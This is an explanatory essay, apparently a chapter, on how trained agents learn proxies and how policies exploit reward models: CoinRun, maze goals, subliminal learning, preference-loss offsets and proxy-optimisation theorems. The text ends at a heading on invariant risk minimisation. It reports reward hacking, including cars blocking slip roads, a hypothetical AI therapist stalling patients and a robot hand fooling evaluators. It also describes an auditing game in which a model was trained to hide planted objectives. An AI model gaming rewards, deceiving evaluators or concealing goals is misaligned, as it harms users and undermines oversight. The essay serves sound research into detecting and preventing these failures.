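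The CoinRun agent had learned two proxies. Its training method, PPO, trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's prediction was much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, from the same rewards and levels.

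### More than tie-breaking

Some alignment researchers dispute the view that training selects the policies with the highest reward and that inductive biases (the tendencies of an architecture and training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others) then break ties. They cite a maze-solving network whose designers trained it to find cheese placed somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. Going to the corner often missed the cheese, so if reward took strict priority, training should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere in the maze, the agent did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. The researchers conclude that it had learned several goals, active in different situations, and that some of these goals do not maximise reward on their own.

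One reply is that hardly anybody holds the strict view, because it predicts that training would nearly always produce a network that memorises its training data. This reply also implies that inductive biases clearly do more than break ties.

The maze result is weaker evidence against tie-breaking than it first appears. A combined rule, such as "go to the corner, then to the cheese once it is near", could earn full reward in the training mazes, so the network's behaviour may still have been one of the tied solutions. The result is still evidence against describing the network by a single goal. The running example shows more clearly that the bias can outweigh a real difference in the loss. With one exception in a hundred, (1, 0) is the only readout with zero loss, yet a run stopped after a hundred steps still relies mostly on the proxy. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in their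 own mazes, where agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese even after it had become an imperfect one.

### Predicting goals from training history

If salience and starvation influence what an agent comes to pursue, we should be able to predict its behaviour in new situations from how it was trained. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small mazes where the goal was a coloured shape. They trained 12 agents on one goal each and then trained copies of these on a second goal, which gave 108 agents in all. They put each agent in mazes with 276 pairs of objects, one pair at a time, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair.

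Training had not determined which object these agents would choose from a pair, because they had only encountered one object at a time. Their preferences were still consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs, predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the balance depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least salient feature. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, however, colour mattered more than shape. An agent trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem instead of a red line 89% of the time. Both teams used PPO and images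 of mazes, so the preference for shape over colour holds only for certain objects and networks.

Goals from early training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew and limited how much it learned to value the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Redness already led it to the new goal, so learning to value the cross shape could add little. Brown and Young note that this resembles gradient starvation.

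Their predictive method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers, w, in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object's value is v = φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features and the matrix S records how salient each feature is and how far the network confuses it with others. The simulated agent reaches its goal with probability σ(v). For a goal without distractors, each step of training changes w in proportion to

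(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ,

where τ is a constant fitted to the data. Learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. If an earlier stage has already brought the new goal's value close to 1/τ, the first factor is close to zero and the new features gain almost nothing.

The salience formula from the running example also applies here. If the network confuses no features and w starts at zero, each feature gains value in proportion to the square of its salience. A shape with k times the salience of the colour therefore accounts for k²/(1 + k²) of the goal's value. The fitted squared saliences are about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. Ignoring confusion between features, the cross accounts for about 66% of a red cross's value and the diamond for about 44% of a red diamond's, consistent with the two agents' preferences.

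To fit the method, Brown and Young added agents trained with distractor objects, bringing the total to 298. Using 57 fitted constants shared by all the agents, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. When the researchers considered only the choice between the two objects, leaving out attempts that reached neither, the figure was 79.03%. Both figures come from the agents used for fitting, but the method's prediction error was only about 1% higher on agents left out of the fit.

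A version that used only the last goal predicted 77.28% of clear cases correctly, so earlier training matters. A version that left out the order of the goals got 87.10%. Order changed some agents' preferences considerably, especially when the goals shared a feature, but it explains little of the overall variation. The experiment covers one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single random seed per agent. It is good evidence that training history can predict goals in a simple world whose features the investigator already knows, but in a large model, finding those features would be much of the work.

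### The form of the objective matters too

Networks trained on different objectives can behave equally well but organise their representations differently. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) compared PPO with DQN, which learns to predict the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. They trained both on the same labyrinth until both solved it consistently, using networks identical up to the readout.

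They then compared how the networks represented pairs of positions. Two positions can be equivalent in the structure of the task but require different moves. For instance, in a two-by-two grid with the goal in one corner, the two squares beside the goal are equivalent, but the agent must go up from one and right from the other. DQN represented equivalent positions similarly, while PPO represented positions similarly when they required the same move.

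The two groupings overlap too little to explain the result, since only 5% of the pairs that share a best move are equivalent. DQN also learns from stored experience, while PPO learns from fresh attempts. To rule out this difference as the cause, the researchers trained a third method, SARSA, which predicts future reward like DQN but learns from fresh attempts like PPO. Its representation resembled DQN's, which makes the objective the likelier cause. The researchers trained SARSA on a smaller labyrinth with some extra reward to help it learn, and retrained DQN and PPO on the smaller labyrinth for comparison.

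The finding fits the split inside the CoinRun agent, where the part that chose moves learned a direction and the part that predicted reward learned a place. But Halvagal and colleagues compared representations by cosine similarity, which depends on the choice of coordinates, so their measurements don't show which information the output uses.

An experiment on Atari games comes closer to showing how a representation affects later learning. The researchers trained agents on one game, replaced their output layers and continued training on another. DQN usually benefited from the earlier game, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. But DQN failed to transfer from Space Invaders to Pong, two games whose screens have different axes of symmetry. The results are averages of three runs, and the researchers describe the link between representation and transfer as a correlation. Nobody has yet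 shown that giving PPO a representation like DQN's would improve its transfer.

### Recovering the intended feature with a new readout

Starvation slows the learning of an intended feature but often doesn't prevent it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on composite images that paired a simple digit with a harder feature below it. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, rather than all of them, a new readout could recover the harder feature almost as accurately as a network trained without the digit.

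This suggests a repair that requires little retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting. The developer keeps the trained body of the network, discards the readout, and trains a new one on a small dataset in which every combination of class and proxy is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on four standard problems. The combination of class and proxy on which a model does worst, such as water birds on land, is called the worst group.

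| Task | Proxy | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

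Average accuracy fell because the average weights each group by its frequency in the training data, where the proxy usually predicts the correct label. The repair roughly matched the best existing method, which requires a group label for every training example and retrains the whole network.

Retraining the readout requires someone to know what the proxy is and to have data that break its link with the class. It also can't add features that the rest of the network hasn't learned. For example, standard image classifiers tend to judge objects by texture instead of shape. On pictures where the two conflict, retraining the readout raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training an entire network on pictures with the texture removed raised it to 81.4%.

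*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.38% to 85.84%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.29% to 77.72%, making them the new group with the lowest accuracy.

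Some units in the network responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and the new readout could keep the lesion units and drop the patch units. Other units responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The new readout kept some of these mixed units, so some reliance on the proxy remained. That conclusion rests on maps of which parts of a picture activate a unit, which Le and colleagues warn may be inaccurate.

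After retraining, the model was more accurate on lesions with a patch than on those without one, in both classes. The researchers had created the malignant examples with patches by pasting patches into the pictures, so the new readout may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. That would be a new proxy, introduced by the data meant to remove the old one.

### What untrained outputs can carry

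Information outside an objective can also reach behaviour without a new readout trained on labelled data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher's outputs picks up a trait of the teacher that those outputs don't appear to contain. In their simplest case, a network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits, with a loss that includes only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights, receives images of pure noise, and learns to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs. Its training includes no digit images or labels, and its loss does not include the digit outputs.

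*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. The students classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.28%, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual students ranged from 26% to 76%.

The auxiliary outputs can carry this information because they read the same representation as the digit outputs. The teacher's loss never changes the auxiliary readout weights, but it changes the representation, which changes the auxiliary outputs. The student can learn from this change because it starts from the same weights as the teacher. Let Δ be the teacher's total movement from those initial weights, and let J contain the derivatives of the auxiliary outputs with respect to the weights, evaluated there. If Δ is small, the teacher's auxiliary outputs differ from the student's initial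 ones by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student along JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is |JΔ|², which cannot be negative, so to first order the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input images are.

That argument covers only the first step. Kitkana and Arora checked the rest of training by comparing the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The two gradients were slightly aligned on about 78% of steps, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the shared component from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. The student's objective therefore didn't require it to learn digits, but a slight alignment repeated over many steps was enough to teach it them.

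Removing the component required labelled digits, so a developer could do it only for a trait they already knew about and had measured. A milder remedy keeps the student's auxiliary outputs close to their initial values early in training, then gradually relaxes this constraint. It left accuracy at 48.97%.

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) reports a similar student accuracy, 54.3%, and tests how far it depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Chauhan and Shah raised the teacher's learning rate so that its weights moved further from their initial values. At one setting, the teacher still classified 94.8% of digits correctly, but its student's accuracy fell to 10.4%. They estimated that the auxiliary outputs still held almost as much information about the digits as before, but the student could no longer use it because its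 own representation and readout no longer corresponded to the teacher's.

They also froze parts of the student. Freezing the first layer reduced accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the output layer reduced it only to 38.2%. So most of the transfer happens through changes in the representation, which the student's untrained digit readout then uses. Both reruns used small networks and handwritten digits, and even the successful students were far less accurate than their teachers. The reruns show how the transfer can happen but provide no estimate of how much would occur between large language models.

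## What happens when a policy is optimised against a proxy

A classifier that relies on a proxy makes errors once its data change. In reinforcement learning, training changes the data, because the policy produces the outputs that the reward model scores, and training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose the readout (0.1, 0.3) from the running example serves as a reward model, and a policy can raise either feature equally easily. Raising the proxy b by one unit adds 0.3 to the reward, while the same increase in the intended feature a adds only 0.1. The reward model's training data always had b = 3a, but the policy's outputs need not satisfy this relation.

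### The preference loss and its offset

The Bradley–Terry loss, −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Now add to the reward any term c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The difference inside the loss becomes

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

so the loss stays the same on every possible comparison. No amount of preference data can determine c(x).

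This freedom is harmless when someone compares answers to one prompt, because every answer gains the same amount. It also makes no difference to the usual way of training a policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the standard objective as

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The constant β sets the strength of this penalty. Adding c(x) to the reward raises the objective by the average of c(x) over the prompts, which the policy cannot change if the prompts come from a fixed dataset. But the offset matters if a developer discards answers below the same score for every prompt. It can also matter in a conversation, where the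 policy's earlier answers become part of the next prompt.

Unlike the offset, a reward for length can in principle change the loss. Adding λ times an answer's length to the reward changes the difference inside the loss by λ times the gap in length between the two answers, which is zero only if they are equally long. But suppose the better answer in the training data is always the longer one, and the gap in length is always k times the gap in quality. For a reward of w₁ × quality + w₂ × length, the loss then depends only on w₁ + kw₂, so rewards with the same value of w₁ + kw₂ are tied, as in the running example. The choice among these tied rewards, unlike the choice of offset, affects how the reward model ranks two answers to the same prompt once a policy produces an answer that is longer but no better.

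Wang and colleagues list verbosity, a deferential or authoritative tone, and formatting among the features that policies exploit. They argue that such features dominate when training reduces a complex preference to one number, and that a policy can produce them more easily than it can improve its reasoning. Developers can try to train a reward model to be invariant to such a feature, or try to remove the feature from the model's representation, but they have to know about it first.

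A language model may also hold beliefs about what reward models prefer. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a 2025 auditing game, run by Marks and colleagues, in which researchers tried to discover a model's hidden objectives. Training had given the model 52 false beliefs about reward models' preferences, and further training had taught it to hide them. For example, it believed that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, and that they penalise nullable types in Kotlin code. The method in *Diff Mining* looks for traces of fine-tuning in a model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. It found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", and several of its top tokens were forms of "AI", the beliefs' common theme. Such words suggest topics to investigate, but an auditor would have to test separately whether the model puts chocolate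 in its recipes.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail by leaving out things that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and an agent whose proxy includes only J of them. The person's utility increases with each of the L attributes, and the proxy increases with each of its J. Resources are limited, so a cost function that also increases with every attribute determines which states are feasible. Each attribute has a minimum value.

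"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) first proves that if the agent's optimisation of the proxy converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy's value, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

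Changing an attribute that the proxy omits doesn't change the proxy's value, just as moving a representation along a readout's null space doesn't change the readout's score. Optimising a policy against the proxy can still degrade the omitted attribute, because it draws on the same resources as the attributes the proxy includes.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical criticism of the model, gives a case with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither attribute is negative. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32, with a utility of about 6.64. Suppose the proxy is x alone and the world starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6.

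At first the agent has spare resources, so it can raise x to about 3.58 without changing y. Utility rises to 6.58, close to the maximum. After that, every increase in x reduces y. At x = 4, y has fallen to 2 and utility is back to 6. Raising x by the last quarter of a unit, to about 4.25, lowers y from 2 to zero and leaves utility at about 4.25. Someone who compared the proxy with utility only in the early stages would have found that they rose together.

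Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Optimising a proxy that included only two of the attributes eventually reduced utility below its starting level, whichever two were included.

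Their second theorem gives the condition under which this must happen, which Neth calls Compactness. For every level of utility u, the states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, optimisation eventually drives utility to u or below, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

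Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong to explain the failure. It is too weak because the failure also depends on how far an attribute can fall. The two-attribute case satisfies Compactness, but if the world starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, optimising x raises utility to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero and this limits the damage. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Replacing x + y with σ(x + y) leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and starting from (3, 3) leads to the same bad outcome, but Compactness fails.

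Neth proposes replacing Compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some unmentioned attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. In the example, no feasible state with y = 0 has a utility above 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3), where optimising the proxy does harm, and fails at (2, 2), where it doesn't. Together with the first theorem, Actual Balance implies that optimisation eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. It explains the example better than Compactness does, and it depends only on the ranking of states. But it is less informative in advance, because checking it requires knowing how bad the world would be without the unmentioned attribute. Like the original theorem, it describes where optimisation ends but not how soon it becomes harmful.

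Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse remedies. If the agent must keep every unmentioned attribute unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. In the example, this stops the agent at x = 3.58. If a person can also replace the proxy at regular intervals, always choosing the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resources, the process converges to the best feasible state. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies mainly because attributes are hard to measure. A less demanding policy is to stop optimising when things start to get worse, which requires only a sense of the direction of change and an agent that lets people switch it off.

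### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Some proxies omit part of what a person wants without any risk of harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward cannot reduce the true reward.

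For example, a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the person values those two rooms more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can clean each room with some probability. A policy that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.6. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen has a lower proxy reward of 0.5 but a higher true reward of 1.5.

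Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected value while lowering that of the true reward. They prove that an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies in a set exactly as the true reward does, provided that the set contains an open set and neither reward gives all the policies the same value. An open set here is a region in which every sufficiently small change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the region.

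A policy's expected reward is a linear function of its visit counts, which record how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Two linear functions on an open region rank every pair of points the same way only if they increase in the same direction. If the proxy and true rewards don't, some small change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other. This is also true among policies that already do well on the proxy, because the set of policies whose proxy reward is within any fixed distance of the best also contains an open set.

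Unhackable proxies are possible more often when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues stated that for any true reward and any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, each policy corresponds to a position t on the line, and the value that any reward function gives it is a constant plus a multiple of t. A reward function can therefore only rank the policies by increasing t, by decreasing t, or all equally. If the proxy and the true reward both distinguish the policies, their rankings are either identical or opposite, so an unhackable proxy must be equivalent to the true reward. This is always the case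 for a set of only two policies, because their visit counts always lie on one line.

The correction excludes only degenerate cases, so the contrast between open and finite sets still holds. If there are finitely many states and actions, the policies that never act at random form a finite set, so useful safe proxies can exist for them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of how the world responds to their actions. For errors in such a model, the corresponding guarantee for finite sets fails even under the corrected conditions.

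Both results about rewards assume that policies are compared by expected reward, that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The theorem about open sets also doesn't apply directly to a neural network with far fewer weights than action probabilities to set, because the policies it can represent contain no open subset of all possible policies. For infinite sets of policies without an open subset, Skalse and colleagues give one example in which a useful safe proxy exists and one in which it doesn't.

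The definition is also very strict. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of just one pair of policies, even if training would never encounter either policy or the loss of true reward is tiny. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change, although the dishwashing reward would rank that policy too low. They acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a perfectly safe proxy, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two imperfect ones.

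### A correlation that breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. It starts from a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward (ρ > 0) over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

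In one of their environments, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic on a motorway. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving. A policy optimised for average speed learned to block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while other cars waited indefinitely to join it. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in ordinary driving didn't show how it would affect total commuting time.

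The definition leads to a bound on the damage. Let Δ_proxy and Δ_true be the policy's gains over the reference policy in proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

Δ_true ≥ [Δ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ.

The quantity χ² measures how much the policy's distribution of states and actions differs from the reference policy's, and it grows quickly if the policy often does things the reference policy rarely does. The bound applies only if the policy never does anything the reference policy never does.

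The inequality follows from splitting the standardised proxy into ρ times the standardised true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). Optimisation can increase either part, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a shift of size χ² can increase the remainder. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

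Suppose ρ = 0.8 and a policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If χ² = 1.44, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.72)/0.8 = 0.35. If the same proxy gain requires a shift of χ² = 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train policies to maximise proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty for language models in two ways. First, it compares how often the trained and reference policies visit each state and action, rather than the probabilities of their actions in each state. This matters because the effects of small changes in action can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Second, the penalty rises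 much more steeply than the KL divergence when the trained policy does something the reference policy did very rarely.

Several penalties were tested in five environments. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
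|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies optimised against the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy every time. The χ² penalty on visits prevented this in all five environments. In the insulin simulation, it recovered most of the improvement available from training on the true reward, while the KL penalty on actions recovered none. In the pandemic simulation, it recovered only about a tenth of the available improvement. The proxy there omitted the political damage some decisions cause, and a penalty can stop a policy from exploiting such an omission but doesn't supply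 the missing information.

The language-model result is weaker support for changing current practice. Each episode is a single answer, so comparing visits is the same as comparing actions, and the only change is from KL to χ². The two medians differ by 0.13, which is less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The "true" reward was also a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on it because they had found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation.

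Choosing the strength of the penalty is also difficult in practice. The theory sets it from ρ, which nobody can calculate without the true reward, and the table reports the strength that did best on the true reward. A developer without the true reward would have to guess. The guess can be less exact with the χ² penalty on visits, which worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions. Estimating ρ for a preference-trained reward model is harder still, because adding an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt changes the correlation across prompts without changing which answer to any prompt is best.

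### Means mistaken for ends

A proxy that correlates very highly with the true reward can still fail if the policy can move far from the reference policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a common error in reward learning can produce this situation. People often choose something for what it leads to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. If the reason is health, a reward model that attributes the choice to taste mistakes a means for an end.

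The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. The best policy always moves on, while the worst stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per step.

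Let M = 20 and ε = 0.02. The best policy spends 50 of every 52 steps in the common state and earns an average of 19/52, or about 0.37, per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because that state leads to the goal. The same policy then earns about 0.40 (21/52) per step in proxy reward, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and gets the worst possible true reward, −1 per step.

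Under the best policy, the correlation between this proxy and the true reward is about 0.995. This gives hardly any protection because the agent spends all its time in a state that the best policy visits once in 52 steps, which makes χ² equal to 51. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is almost exact here. It allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.498 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 0.496.

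Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their three-state example. They add each state's true reward, weighted by 1 − β, to its value, which reflects the rewards expected later, weighted by β. They call β the degree of conflation. However small β is, optimising this mixture leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. This happens because the agent can't often visit a rewarding state but can visit a valuable, unrewarding state without limit.

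They also show how preference training can cause the error. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and take into account what each step leads to, but the loss treats their choices as judgements of immediate reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, optimising this reward produces the worst policy for every ε, as long as M exceeds a modest threshold. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the loss assumes the wrong model of how people choose.

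The proofs cover only this small example, but reinforcement learning agents have behaved similarly. In earlier experiments with learned rewards on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to fetch a key, and completing the level ended the game. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist that keeps a patient repeating the first easy exercises of a treatment, since a cured patient would provide no further reward. They expect that a responsible provider would notice and correct this, but the system might then keep the patient at another intermediate step.

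### Evaluators who see only part of the outcome

Human feedback can also make a reward model inaccurate when the evaluator is mistaken about what happened. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the camera and the ball, and the evaluators rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such feedback as a judgement of the behaviour that the evaluator believed they saw. Positive feedback for the hovering hand would then count as evidence that the evaluator values grasping.

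They describe each piece of behaviour by the strengths of a set of features. The evaluator attaches a value to each feature, and the true value of the behaviour is the sum of these values weighted by the features' actual strengths. The feedback is the same sum, but weighted by the strengths that the evaluator believes are present. Let E be the linear map from feature values to feedback, and Λ the map from feature values to true values. Someone who knows both maps can infer the true values from the feedback up to an ambiguity of

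Λ(ker E ∩ V),

where ker E is the null space of E, and V contains the feature values that were possible to begin with. The ambiguity consists of differences in what the evaluator might want that would change the true value of some behaviour but leave all the feedback the same. It disappears if the actual features of every possible behaviour are a linear combination of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the examples.

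In one example, a person evaluates computer code by whether it is valid, whether it is simple, and whether it contains syntax errors or security vulnerabilities. The person sees four pieces of code, one of which is valid but has a vulnerability that they miss. Because they believe none of the four has a vulnerability, their feedback is the same whether they hate vulnerabilities or like them. A learner could therefore infer a reward that favours vulnerable code without contradicting any of the feedback.

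The ambiguity goes away if we add a fifth piece of code that is valid and has a vulnerability the person notices. Suppose the person values validity at 2 and a vulnerability at −4. They give the code with the hidden vulnerability a score of 2, and the code with the visible one a score of −2. A learner who knows what the person believed attributes the difference of −4 to the vulnerability, and can then correct the first score to −2. A learner who takes both scores as judgements of the actual code has two pieces with the same features but different scores. If the person was right about the other three pieces, a least-squares fit averages the two scores and values a vulnerability at −2, half the correct penalty.

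The correction requires the learner to know that the first piece of code has a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it. If developers had a reliable way to detect such flaws, they could show them to the evaluator. Lang and Forré recognise that nobody is likely to know a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model is sufficient if it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the correct model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large pretrained models, assuming that linear combinations of those representations include the concepts that people use. They report no experiments with this theoretical proposal.

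## Objectives that require invariance

If a designer knows that a particular change to the input, such as padding an answer without adding content, shouldn't affect the output, they can add a penalty to the objective that grows when the output responds to that change. If they can't name the change, they can collect data from several environments, meaning data sources in which the proxy and the intended feature are related differently, and penalise reliance on any relationship that varies between them.

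### A second environment

In the running example, every training input had b = 3a. Suppose the developer adds a second environment in which b = a. Zero loss in the first environment still requires w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, and zero loss in the second requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. Subtracting the equations gives w₂ = 0, so only the readout (1, 0) fits both environments. The direction (3, −1) is no longer unobserved, because moving along it changes w₁ + w₂.

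The developer can get this result without a penalty. When the two environments are pooled in equal parts, the ordinary loss has its only minimum at (1, 0). Gradient descent reaches it from any starting point, but slowly, because the loss is about 34 times less curved in its flattest direction than in its steepest. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that if some model can reach zero error in every environment, minimising the pooled error is a sensible way to look for it. They suggest that many labelling tasks come close to this case, because a person produced the label by looking at the same picture that the model receives. Predicting the result of a tumour biopsy from an X-ray is different, because the X-ray may not contain enough information to determine the result.

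Pooling fails once the intended feature predicts the label imperfectly. Let the label be y = a + e, where a and the noise e are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the proxy be b = 3y in the first environment and b = y in the second. Without noise, this is the same example as before. The readout (1, 0) now has a mean squared error of 1 in both environments, because it can't predict e. Pooled training instead ends at (1/3, 1/3), with an average error of 1/3. In a new environment where b = −3y, that readout's error is about 6.8, while the error of (1, 0) is still 1.

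The link between b and the label changes between the two environments, but the pooled loss is still lower when the readout uses b, because b carries information about e that a lacks. Minimising the error in the worse of the two environments doesn't help either, since it gives the readout (0.4, 0.4), which has an error of 0.4 in both training environments and about 8.1 in the new one. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, a solution to this worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. The weights here are ¼ and ¾, so worst-case training amounts to pooling in different proportions.

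### Invariant risk minimisation

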